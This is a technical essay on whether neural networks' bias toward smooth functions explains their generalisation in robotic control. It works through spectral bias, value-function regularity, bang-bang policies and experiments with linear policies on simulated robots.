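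Gradient descent may not be the main source of the bias towards smooth functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which gradient-free search methods were as likely as gradient descent to find networks that generalised well. They therefore studied untrained networks with random weights.

They drew the weights and constants at random, evaluated each network on a regular grid of two-dimensional inputs, and treated the result as a greyscale image. They then measured the image's complexity by its Fourier frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. Almost all the random ReLU networks computed functions of low complexity, however deep or wide the network and however large its weights.

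The result depends on the activation function, the non-linear rule that each unit applies. With tanh (an S-shaped curve), sine or bell-shaped functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Scaling explains much of this. Doubling the weights and constants of a ReLU unit doubles its output without changing its shape, whereas doubling those of a tanh unit makes its curve more like a sudden step. Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the influence of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity.

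Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up sine waves, and its weights are the waves' amplitudes and shifts. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it as easily as any other network, but they found it "practically useless" because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Gradient descent evidently does not supply enough bias by itself, so the network's design has to contribute.

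A network's complexity before training also correlated strongly with its complexity afterwards. This makes sense if most settings of the weights compute simple functions, since a search through them will probably find a simple fit before a complicated one. However, the three measures agreed closely on these networks, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for smooth functions from a preference for short programs. Strings of bits provide a better test because the two preferences can conflict there.

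### Does smoothness go with good generalisation?

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) is the largest early study of this question. It predates today's large models and covers only fully connected networks that classify small images. Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 of these networks, varying the width from 1 to 65,536 units and the depth up to 65 layers, and using five activation functions and five optimisation methods across the set. To separate generalisation from how well the networks fit the training data, they mostly compared networks that had fitted every training label, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10.

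They measured smoothness using the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and they averaged it over the test images. If we add a little random noise to an image, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the square of the norm at that image. The norm therefore describes typical steepness near real images, unlike the Lipschitz constant.

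Novak and colleagues found that networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all the datasets they considered. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. True labels, shifted and flipped copies of the training images, ReLU units, and small batches instead of the full dataset each improved generalisation and lowered the norm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks were much less sensitive near the training images than far away from them. The number of creases along a path between images was a less useful measure because it depends heavily on the number of units.

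Correlations like these do not show that smoothness causes good generalisation. Random labels, for example, make the function steep, because the network has to give similar images different answers, and they also ruin its test accuracy. The Jacobian norm is also an imperfect measure of smoothness because it uses probabilities, which flatten out as a network becomes confident. For two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the underlying score. Going from 50% to 99% confidence therefore reduces the norm by a factor of about 25, even if the score is as steep as before. Novak and colleagues derived a similar relation and report that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as we would expect from confident mistakes.

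Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the bias directly in much larger models from CLIP, a family that OpenAI trained to match images with text. In one version, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones that have a rounded corner, then measured the model's sensitivity to broad, gradual patterns in an image and to fine detail. As they rounded the corner more, sensitivity to broad patterns barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22, while sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33. Total variation between pairs of images, the measure from earlier work, stayed at about 0.31. "Frequency" in this experiment refers to patterns within an image, so the result is more about which features the model relies on than about how often its output changes direction.

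The strength of bias that worked best varied by task. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from sources unlike their training data, while models with a weaker bias were better at resisting small alterations that an attacker had computed for that specific model. The second result is surprising if we think of a simple function as one whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly. These experiments are better evidence about causes than a comparison of unrelated networks, but changing the activation function can also make a model easier or harder to train.

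*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study in theoretical physics, isolates the effect of smoothness more cleanly. Its aim was to compute correlators, functions that describe how fluctuations at different points of a physical system are related, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. In the main experiments, each correlator is a function G(z) for z between 0 and 1, and a symmetry relates G(z) to G(1 − z). The researchers trained small networks to satisfy this symmetry and supplied only the function's behaviour near zero and its value at one other point.

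Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, because we can add ripples that respect the symmetry and vanish at the known point. But the networks came within a few percent of the physical function in every example, judged against exact solutions where they exist and independent calculations elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues then compared the physical functions with altered versions that also obey the symmetry, and by several measures the physical functions were among the smoothest. They also repeated some reconstructions without a neural network, using polynomials and a penalty on high-order terms. This also worked when the penalty had the right strength, which suggests that smoothness itself produced the good results. However, the right strength varied from case to case and was hard to choose without knowing the answer, whereas the networks needed no such tuning.

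ReLU networks gave worse results here than networks with tanh or similarly smooth units, even though *Neural Redshift* found the most reliable simplicity bias in ReLU networks. These findings are compatible because a ReLU network's function can have almost all its energy in low frequencies and still contain kinks, which do harm when the target function has none.

### Networks without the bias

Engineers can weaken or remove spectral bias. One method, Fourier features, replaces an input x with a list of values such as sin(kx) and cos(kx) for many different k. A rapidly varying function of x can then be a slowly varying function of those values. The features make nearby inputs easier to tell apart, which lowers the kernel value between them. If K₁₂ in the earlier example drops from 0.495 to 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0.605 and 0.405. At t = 5 the remaining errors are about 5% and 13%, compared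 with 0.7% and 95% before, so the network now learns the difference between the two targets almost as quickly as their average.

Changing the activation function can have the same effect. Hoogland's essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* cites work showing that a "hat" function, which rises and falls in straight lines, eliminates the bias. The essay adds that the researchers behind both methods report improved performance on some image tasks. Hoogland concludes that spectral bias results largely from the choice of activation function and cannot be the whole explanation.

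Defenders of the smoothness explanation can accept most of this. A network that stores a single picture by turning pixel positions into colours must reproduce sharp edges and fine texture, so weakening a strong preference for slow variation should help. *Neural Redshift* makes a similar point about modular arithmetic, where designs that favour complex functions can do better. These cases contradict only the idea that smoothness always helps, but they do narrow premise 1. The bias belongs to networks built from certain common components, and people may have kept those components because they suited the tasks they were trying to solve.

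### What depth adds

Hoogland has a more serious objection. Spectral bias occurs in shallow networks as well as deep ones, so it cannot explain why deep networks do better. Evidence from random networks supports him, since adding layers to ReLU networks did not change their complexity. Any advantage deep networks have must therefore come from something other than a stronger preference for simple functions.

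He proposes instead that depth suits problems with sequential steps. Adding long numbers, for example, only requires knowing how to add two digits and repeating that procedure. A shallow network has to produce the whole answer in one step, much like a lookup table that fills in the gaps between its entries.

A deep network can compute a sawtooth function with far fewer hidden units than a network with one hidden layer. Two ReLU units can compute the "tent" function, which on the interval from 0 to 1 rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the function again to its own output produces two teeth, and each further application doubles the number. After ten applications in total, the graph has 1,024 straight pieces, and the deep network has used only 20 hidden units. A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for each of the 1,023 corners where these pieces meet.

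But this example concerns what a deep network can represent, and training may never find such a solution. Hoogland notes that networks often fail to learn functions of this kind, and that trained ReLU networks have far fewer straight pieces than they could have. The sawtooth is also extremely jagged, so the advantage it illustrates doesn't come from smoothness. Hoogland concludes that smoothness may be necessary for neural networks to succeed but is not sufficient to explain why deep ones do.

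### A theorem on the need for smoothness

Litman and Guo use the bump construction described earlier, in which two networks train identically but differ at a new input, to prove a theorem they title "Smoothness is necessary". Predicting test behaviour from training requires some assumption that rules out such bumps.

Assumptions other than smoothness can also make prediction possible. Suppose we know that a function of 11 bits is the parity of some subset of them, but not which subset. Eleven suitably chosen examples are enough to identify the subset, which lets us predict the output for every other string. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, so these predictions don't rely on similar inputs having similar outputs.

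Even where smoothness is the right assumption, it may not provide much help. Litman and Guo prove a second theorem for data on a surface of dimension d and networks with m continuous derivatives, where m is greater than d/2. They bound the part of the change in test predictions that one cannot infer from the training outputs. If n training points cover the surface evenly and the network's derivatives stay under control, the bound shrinks in proportion to

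n^−(m/d − 1/2)

A hundred times as much data makes the bound a thousand times smaller when d = 2 and m = 4, but only 37% smaller when d = 100 and m = 60. Litman and Guo therefore describe the result as most useful for low-dimensional data. It does not cover ReLU networks, because their creases violate the assumption about derivatives.

This bound also concerns only whether we can predict what the network will do, and a network can be predictable but wrong. To bound the error, Litman and Guo need another term, which measures the roughness of the difference between the target and the network's initial function. This term is small only if the target is smooth too. If the target is a policy that switches abruptly from passing a post on the left to passing it on the right, the term is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

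## Whether the functions needed for control are smooth

Premise 2 concerns three functions. The dynamics give a system's next state from its current state and the agent's action. The policy gives the action for each state. The value function gives the total future reward expected from each state, usually with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Some learning methods train a network on one of these functions, and others on two or all three. Premise 2 can therefore hold for one method and fail for another, even on the same robot.

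### Dynamics and contact

Newton's laws make many dynamics very smooth. Take a brick with a mass of 1 kg on a frictionless surface, a standard example in MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and the action is a horizontal force u. If the force stays constant for a time step of h seconds, then

new x = x + hv + ½h²u

new v = v + hu

Both formulas are linear, so the dynamics have no curvature. They also barely stretch distances. If we plot each brick's position in metres against its velocity in metres per second, the straight-line distance between two bricks that receive the same force grows by a factor of at most 1.005 in one step with h = 0.01.

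Contact can make the dynamics discontinuous. Suppose a ball falls from 1 metre onto a hard floor and rebounds at its landing speed, about 4.4 metres per second. A second ball, dropped at the same moment from 1 millimetre higher, lands about 0.2 milliseconds later. During that interval one ball is moving up and the other down, so their velocities differ by about 8.9 metres per second. Starting the balls closer together shortens the interval but does not reduce the difference. If a time step ends within the interval, the function that maps the state at the start of the step to the state at the end has a jump.

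This jump matters little because the two balls move almost identically again once both have bounced, so a value function that adds up rewards over many steps will hardly change. Other contacts have lasting effects. If a walking robot's toe catches a kerb that it would have cleared a millimetre higher, the robot may fall.

Real materials compress slightly, and many simulators treat contact as a stiff spring. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, each millimetre of compression adds 100 newtons of force, about ten times the weight of the ball. The dynamics are then continuous but very steep. A network with a strict limit on its steepness can approximate such an impact only by spreading it over a wider range of heights.

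### When the value function is smooth

Suppose that for any given action the dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most K per step, and that the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance. Start two copies of the system a distance d apart and give them the same actions. After n steps they are at most Kⁿd apart, so their rewards differ by at most K_R × Kⁿ × d, and the discount multiplies this by γⁿ. Over all future steps,

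difference in total reward ≤ K_R × d × (1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = K_R × d / (1 − γK)

The sum is finite only if γK is below 1. From either state, the agent could copy the action sequence that is best from the other, so the best achievable totals also differ by no more than this sum. The optimal value function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_R/(1 − γK), even if the optimal policy is discontinuous. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves the same bound for dynamics that may be random.

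With K_R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9 when K = 0.9 (neighbouring states move closer together) and about 198 when K = 1.005. When K = 1.02, γK = 1.0098, so the sum is infinite and gives no bound. Such small changes in K matter because a discount of 0.99 gives substantial weight to roughly the next hundred steps.

Gelada and colleagues call the condition K < 1/γ "relatively strong" in practice. They add that it is unnecessary when episodes have a finite length, because the sum then has finitely many terms. But the resulting bound can be too large to be useful. For K = 1.02 and episodes of 1,000 steps, it is about 1.75 million.

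The value function can also be smooth when the condition fails. If we lengthen the brick's time step to 0.04 seconds, K rises to about 1.02. But the distance between two bricks under the same force grows in proportion to time, not exponentially, and adding up the actual distances gives a bound of about 500. The formula with K doesn't capture this because it applies the worst possible stretching at every step. *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) gives the continuous-time version of the condition. The value function is Lipschitz if the discount rate is greater than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

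Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, work out what remains true when γK is above 1. They study the value function of a fixed policy, so K now describes the system together with the policy's reactions. They also assume that no two states are more than some distance D apart. Two trajectories can then separate exponentially for a while, but never by more than D, and the closer together they start, the longer this takes. By the time they are far apart, the discount has reduced the importance of the remaining rewards. Harder and Peitz prove that, for a Lipschitz reward and some constant A,

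|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ A × (distance from x to y)^β, where β = ln(1/γ) / ln K

A function with this property is Hölder continuous with exponent β. For γ = 0.99 and K = 1.02, β is about 0.51. Making the bound 10 times smaller then requires states to be about 93 times closer together, compared with 10 times for a Lipschitz function. The value function cannot jump, but it can be infinitely steep, as the square root of x is at zero.

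One of Harder and Peitz's examples has states between 0 and 1, dynamics that turn x into x^K, and a reward of x. The slope of the value function at x = 1 is 1 + γK + (γK)² + …. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this is about 198 for K = 1.005 and infinite for K = 1.02. The logistic map, which turns x into 4x(1 − x), is a worse case. Its graph is a parabola and the reward is again x, but for any discount factor from ½ up to 1, the value function is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. They take this result from earlier work on chaos.

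They also prove that a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Physical systems always have some noise, so non-differentiable value functions may not occur in practice. But their formula allows the value function to be steeper when there is less noise.

### Stopping a brick in the least time

Smooth dynamics do not guarantee a smooth policy either. Suppose the brick has to come to rest at x = 0 as quickly as possible, using a force between −1 and 1 newton. The best plan is to push at full force and then brake at full force. Braking from velocity v takes a distance of v²/2. The states in which the brick has exactly that much room form a switching curve, which *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) writes as

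x + sign(v) × v²/2 = 0

To the right of this curve the best force is −1, and to the left it is +1. The best force therefore jumps by 2 newtons between states that can be as close together as we like. We can also work out the least time T:

right of the curve: T = v + 2√(x + v²/2)

left of the curve: T = −v + 2√(v²/2 − x)

Suppose the brick is moving left at 1 metre per second. If it starts at x = 0.5, it has exactly enough room to brake and stops at the target after 1 second. If it starts 1 centimetre further away, it needs 1.01 seconds. But if it starts 1 centimetre closer, it overshoots and has to come back, which takes 1.2 seconds. Starting only 0.1 millimetres closer still adds 0.02 seconds. The extra time is proportional to the square root of the missing braking distance, so T gets steeper without limit as we approach the curve from the left. From the right, its slope at the curve is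 only 1 second per metre. For a brick moving right, the steep side is on the right.

*Partial Lipschitz regularity of the minimum time function for sub-Riemannian control systems* (2022) notes that the minimum time function T is Hölder continuous with exponent ½. This makes it harder to compute. *Construction of the Minimum Time Function for Linear Systems* (2018) predicts that the error of its numerical method will shrink only with the square root of the step size, so halving the error requires steps a quarter as long.

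Colombo, Nguyen and Nguyen (2012), in *Non-Lipschitz points and the SBV regularity of the minimum time function*, study a broad class of linear systems with N state variables. In these systems the least time is continuous, with a Hölder exponent of 1/N, and it can be infinitely steep only on a set of at most N − 1 dimensions. For the brick, N is 2 and the infinitely steep points lie along the switching curve, away from most states.

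A good policy can also avoid some of the switching. From x = 0.51, the brick can brake steadily at 98% of full force and stop at the target after 1.02 seconds, just 0.01 seconds later than the optimum. If we change the goal, the jump can disappear altogether. Suppose we remove the limit on the force and minimise the total of x² + v² + u² over time instead of the duration. The best policy is then

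u = −x − √3 × v

This policy is linear with a Lipschitz constant of 2, and its value function is quadratic. The brick's dynamics have not changed, so premise 2 depends on the controller's objective as well as on the dynamics.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or right

Some tasks require a jump in the control policy even if we only want an acceptable result. Suppose a robot stands 1 metre in front of a wall that is 2 metres wide, and its goal is 1 metre behind the middle of the wall. From the centre line, the routes around the left and right ends are both 2.83 metres long. If the robot starts 1 centimetre to the right, the best route is 7 millimetres shorter. The length of the best route never changes by more than the distance the robot moves, so the value function is not steep, although it has a crease on the centre line. But the best initial direction jumps by 90 degrees at the centre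 line, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right.

We saw earlier that a policy with discrete actions must jump if it sometimes goes left and sometimes right. A similar argument applies here, even though the robot can move in any direction. If its velocity is a Lipschitz function of its position, two robots that start very close together stay close for any finite time. If one of them passes the wall on the left, so does any other that starts close enough, and the same is true on the right. The starting points that lead left and those that lead right therefore form two disjoint open sets, which cannot fill the line in front of the wall. From at least one starting point, the robot gets stuck or hits the wall.

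A steeper policy narrows the band of starting points that cause trouble, and a small disturbance will usually push the robot out of it. The designer can also let the robot remember which side it chose, or have it choose a side at random. Both of these remedies work because the robot's velocity no longer depends only on its position.

Swinging up a pendulum that hangs straight down involves a similar choice, because the motor can start in either direction. *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function* (2023) computes the nonsmooth optimal value function for this task and trains a simple neural network to reproduce it. A function with a few creases can still be easy for a network to approximate.

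### Policies that use only extreme actions

Controllers that switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other are known as bang-bang controllers. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when they are optimal. Suppose the force a enters the dynamics linearly and must lie between −1 and 1. Let m be the amount of future reward that an extra unit of force would bring at this moment, and let c(a) be the cost of using the force. The best action is the one that maximises

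m × a − c(a)

If force is not penalised, this is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The best action is 1 when m is positive and −1 when m is negative, however small m is. If the penalty is |a|, the best action is 1, 0 or −1. If the penalty is a², the best action is m/2, limited to between −1 and 1, so the force changes gradually with m.

Seyde and colleagues then tested how much simulated robots need torques between the largest and smallest values. The usual policy network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, from which the agent draws each torque. They replaced it with a network that could choose only the largest or smallest value for each torque. They trained both versions with four learning algorithms on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a dog.

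The restricted policies generally did as well as the ordinary ones, but they earned less reward for balancing a pole on a cart when large forces were penalised, because they could never apply a small force. One algorithm also did worse with a restricted policy on the cart tasks more generally, and another did worse on a task in which a robot finger spins an object.

The ordinary policies could apply moderate torques but often applied extreme ones, particularly on the finger, walker and four-legged tasks. Seyde and colleagues also trained restricted policies to copy the trained ordinary policies. The copies did surprisingly well on every task except the humanoid.

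Such abrupt policies were about as robust as the other kind when Seyde and colleagues changed the simulated robots' masses and friction, or added noise and delays to their sensors. The researchers suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps. The brick example shows how a jumpy policy can produce smooth motion. If the force on the brick alternates between 1 and −1 newton every 0.01 seconds, its velocity varies by only 1 centimetre per second and its position by 0.025 millimetres.

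These results count against premise 2 as a claim about policies, but they partly reflect the choice of tasks. Six of the eight tasks did not penalise large actions, and theory predicts extreme actions in that case. On real robots, constant switching wastes energy and wears out parts. When Seyde and colleagues penalised large or rapidly changing actions, the policies became smoother but only slightly more robust, and they could do worse on the original task.

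Networks could also produce these experimental results without being good at learning jagged functions. As with the robot and the post, the probability of each action can change gradually even where the chosen action jumps. If the boundaries between actions are few and have simple shapes, the network can learn them from a moderate amount of data.

### Simple dynamics with a fractal value function

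In the worst case there are very many boundaries. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a system with two actions and a state that is a single number s between 0 and 1. The number of future steps that matter is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ).

Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^(−H), which flips the digit in place H if we ignore carrying. The reward is 1 if the first digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for action 1.

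The agent's goal is to get as many ones as possible into the first place. It can change a digit only as that digit moves from place H + 1 to place H, so the best policy is to take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0, and action 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, H is 10 and the policy depends on the eleventh binary digit of s, so it has 2,048 pieces as s goes from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, it has 2^101 pieces.

The dynamics for each action consist of at most three straight pieces, but the optimal value function is a fractal with no defined slope at any point. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces a policy made of straight pieces needs to earn even 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with H.

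The difficulty arises because each step doubles the gap between nearby states, so K is 2, far above the limit of 1/γ. The policy is still a very short program, since it reads only one digit. If a network received the binary digits as separate inputs, the policy would depend on only one input and be easy to represent. How easily a network can represent parity also depends on the encoding.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random systems whose dynamics had at most four straight pieces, with a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

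One study examined a system whose optimal policy had 765 pieces and whose optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state, had about 40,000. A standard algorithm that learns the Q-function failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. But a planner that used learned dynamics to look three steps ahead, and then relied on the imperfect Q-function, was almost optimal. Where the dynamics are simpler than the policy, a network can learn the dynamics and leave the rough policy to search.

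Such cases may be rare in robotics. Dong and colleagues looked for realistic tasks whose optimal Q-function a large network could not represent, and found none. The tasks they tried included simulated humanoids, a hand turning a cube and a robot arm moving objects. Planning helped considerably on the simulated humanoid but little on simpler bodies. They suspect that those simpler tasks have much less complicated value functions.

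### How much data smoothness saves

Even a smooth function can require an enormous number of examples. Suppose we want to learn a function of d inputs from n noisy examples, and all we know about it is that it has s derivatives of limited size. A classical result in statistics gives the best rate that any method can guarantee for all such functions:

mean squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s + d))

Halving the mean squared error therefore requires 2 × 2^(d/2s) times as many examples. This factor grows exponentially with the dimension d, which is one form of the "curse of dimensionality". It depends only on the ratio of d to s, so doubling the number of derivatives reduces it as much as halving the number of inputs.

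| Number of inputs | One derivative | Two derivatives | Six derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 times the data | 3.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 13 | 181 times | 19 times | 4.2 times |
| 17 | 724 times | 38 times | 5.3 times |

The policy for the standard simulated Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, receives 17 numbers at each step. If a function of these inputs has one derivative, halving the mean squared error of an estimate of it takes about 724 times as much data, compared with 5.7 times for a function of three inputs. The 17-input function would need almost six derivatives to be learned as efficiently as the three-input one.

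Functions in control often don't have that many derivatives. A crease limits a function to about one, and a Hölder exponent of ½ counts as half a derivative, which raises the factor for 17 inputs to about 262,000. These figures are worst cases, because they allow the function to be rough everywhere. The brick's least time is rough only along one curve, and a method that finds the curve can do much better. Special structure in a task can also help. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) argues that deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when solving the equations that define optimal value functions. Smoothness alone does not explain why learning from 17 measurements should be practical.

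### The states that a robot actually visits

The Cheetah's 17 measurements do not vary independently, because its policy sets the torques according to the state, and the torques then determine how the state changes. If the states a robot visits lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the number that matters for learning is the dimension of that surface.

In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) study the states that a system can reach from one starting state when it briefly runs the policies that training produces. They prove that if the system has k action variables, these states concentrate near a surface of at most 2k + 1 dimensions, however many variables describe the full state. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics without randomness, in which the actions enter linearly, and a policy network with one very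 wide hidden layer whose weights stay close to their initial values during training.

The total of at most 2k + 1 dimensions comes from adding up the ways in which the state can change. Each of the k action variables pushes the state in one direction, which gives k dimensions. The effect of a push also changes slightly as the state moves, which gives up to k more. The last dimension comes from the system's own motion. The theorem leaves out smaller effects, which shrink with the cube of the running time.

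For the Cheetah, which has six torques, the theorem gives an upper limit of 13 dimensions, though the true dimension may be lower. If the function has one derivative, halving the mean squared error would still take 181 times as much data with 13 dimensions, compared with 724 times as much with 17.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore estimated the dimension from states that trained policies visited in four simulated tasks, including the Cheetah. They used a statistical method that works with data spread unevenly over curved surfaces. In all four tasks, the estimate was below 2k + 1 and far below the number of state variables.

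A second experiment compares the states a system can reach with the states it reaches under neural policies. The system is a chain of three to ten variables in which a single action drives the last variable and each variable drives the one before it. A suitable sequence of actions can bring the chain to any state. But when Tiwari and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly chosen neural policies and collected 500,000 states, the estimated dimension of those states stayed below 3 for every chain length. The low dimension must therefore come from the policies as well as the physics.

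The researchers also replaced one layer in the networks of a standard learning algorithm with a layer designed for data near low-dimensional surfaces. This improved performance on four tasks that involve controlling complicated bodies. On two tasks with a simulated dog, the original algorithm failed to learn, while the modified one did far better. The result fits the theory, but the new layer may also have made the networks easier to train for some other reason.

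The theorem covers a short run from a single starting state. A robot that starts in many places and runs for longer visits many such surfaces, which together may fill more dimensions than any one alone. The estimates from trained policies are somewhat reassuring because they come from complete runs. But a low dimension reduces the need for data only if the robot stays near the states it has already visited. A shove or a slippery floor can move it away from them in any of the remaining directions, where the policy may have no nearby examples.

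## What generalisation experiments in control show

A robot can meet unfamiliar inputs when it starts in a new pose, is pushed, carries a heavy load, has to grip an object with a new shape, or has its camera moved. Success with one kind of change does not guarantee success with another.

Many well-known results test none of these changes. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* that the usual benchmarks for agents that learn from recorded expert behaviour, including the simulated bodies Ant and Humanoid, evaluate an agent under its training conditions. The measurements leave out the lengths of a body's limbs, because these are assumed never to change. A high score therefore shows mainly that a policy can handle the states it reaches while walking normally, which may be very close to its training states.

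### Linear policies on simulated robots

When networks first learned to control these bodies, researchers largely credited the networks for the success. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested this by training two much simpler kinds of policy. The first was linear:

torques = W × measurements + b

For the Cheetah, which has 17 measurements and six torques, W and b contain only 108 numbers. The other kind was a radial-basis policy, which feeds random weighted sums of the measurements through a sine function, then applies a linear policy to the results. The random weights stay fixed, so training adjusts only the linear policy.

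Rajeswaran and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on six bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared the results with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, a standard algorithm.

| Body | Linear | Radial-basis | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
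| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy reached at least 86% of the network's score on all six bodies, and the radial-basis policy outscored the network on five of them.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies with an even simpler method in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They added a small random table of numbers to W and ran the robot, then subtracted the same table from W and ran it again. After trying many such tables, they moved W towards the changes that earned more reward. Their best linear policies for the Humanoid scored over 11,500, the highest published reward at the time.

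In the Humanoid task, the body earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen. Mania and colleagues note that it can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Staying upright could therefore account for most of the roughly 6,000 points in the table, but for less than half of a score of 11,500.

Linear policies also have limits. After ten million steps on the Cheetah, Mania and colleagues' method reached 5,024, while soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks, reached about 11,500. The linear policies were slightly ahead on the Hopper and the Walker. Over 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on most bodies but only 20% on the Walker. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) describes a similar method for learning from an expert. That method did not become competitive on the Ant or the Humanoid within a reasonable training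 time.

These results support part of premise 2. A linear policy has no curvature, so acceptable policies for these tasks can be very smooth. But the results weaken the case that networks succeed because of a special bias. If 108 numbers are enough to make the Cheetah run, classical theory can explain the reliable fit by the small size of the function class. A network may still find a good policy because it is biased toward smooth functions, but these benchmarks cannot show that it needs this bias.

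### Pushes and new starting poses

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested how a trained robot copes when it leaves its usual path. In the standard tasks, a body always starts in nearly the same pose, and the run usually ends if it falls. A walker trained this way walks well from an upright start but falls after a small push and cannot get up. A swimmer cannot turn back if someone changes its heading. The published abstract of *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* calls all three kinds of policy "remarkably brittle" and reports that the networks were no more robust than the others.

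The researchers then made the training more varied. In some runs the walker started lying on the ground, and the swimmer and the ant started with random headings. The researchers adjusted the rewards to match and stopped ending runs after a fall. They tested the walker and the hopper by pushing each one for half a second and measuring how far it travelled. None of the policies had been pushed in training, but those trained with varied starts performed best. Letting runs continue after a fall, while keeping the usual narrow range of starts, did not help as much.

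The kind of policy mattered less. On the varied walker task, a radial-basis policy with 500 sine features scored highest, followed by the neural network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.

Data coverage explains this pattern better than smoothness does. The linear policy was smooth everywhere, but when trained on a narrow range of states it failed after a small push, as the network did. Training from varied starting states reduces the distance d in premise 3's error bound, 2Kd. Smoothness may still have helped the policies fill the gaps between those varied training states.

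Policies did not need to be smooth to cope with changed masses and friction either. Seyde and colleagues' policies, which applied only extreme torques, did about as well as ordinary ones.

### Smoother models and faster learning

If smoothness causes good generalisation, making a learned function smoother should improve results. Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, tested this with DreamerV3. This system learns a model of its surroundings and trains its policy on runs that it simulates inside the model. It summarises each situation as a table of probabilities, which it computes from its memory of earlier steps and the latest observation. Sonigra and Kumar added a penalty on how fast those probabilities change with the inputs:

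new loss = usual loss + λ × average squared size of the derivatives

The penalty applies only at states in the training data, so it does not restrict the function in regions the robot never visits. Sonigra and Kumar also reduce λ as training proceeds, because a strong preference for smoothness should help most when data are scarce.

With the same settings for every DeepMind Control task, adding the penalty raised the average score by 17.7% after a million steps, measured relative to the system's score on each task without it. On six harder walking, running and hopping tasks the average gain was 34.6%, but much of this came from making the hopper hop, where the score rose from 81.8 to 197.4, a gain of 141%. Gains on the other five tasks averaged about 13% and ranged from 1.6% for making the walker stand to 36.8% for making it run. The gains were smaller when the system learned from images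 instead of physical measurements.

This is fairly direct evidence that a smoothness penalty can help in control, because the comparison changes only the penalty. The comparison measures how much an agent learns from limited experience of a task, not how well it copes with a push or a heavier body. It is less clear what became smoother, because the penalty acts on the system's summary of its observations and affects its predictions of the next state only indirectly. The penalty also applies to probabilities, so it could fall just because the system became more confident, as could the measure Novak and colleagues used.

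### Steadier motion

Smoothing the policy itself has a more practical purpose. A steep policy turns small errors in the sensors into large changes in the torques, which makes a real robot shake. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, note that early penalties smoothed the policy over the whole state space, which left it unable to react sharply where it needed to. A later method, L2C2, considers only the neighbourhood of each step the robot takes. It picks a random state close to that step and penalises

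(difference between the policy's outputs at the two states) / (distance between the states)

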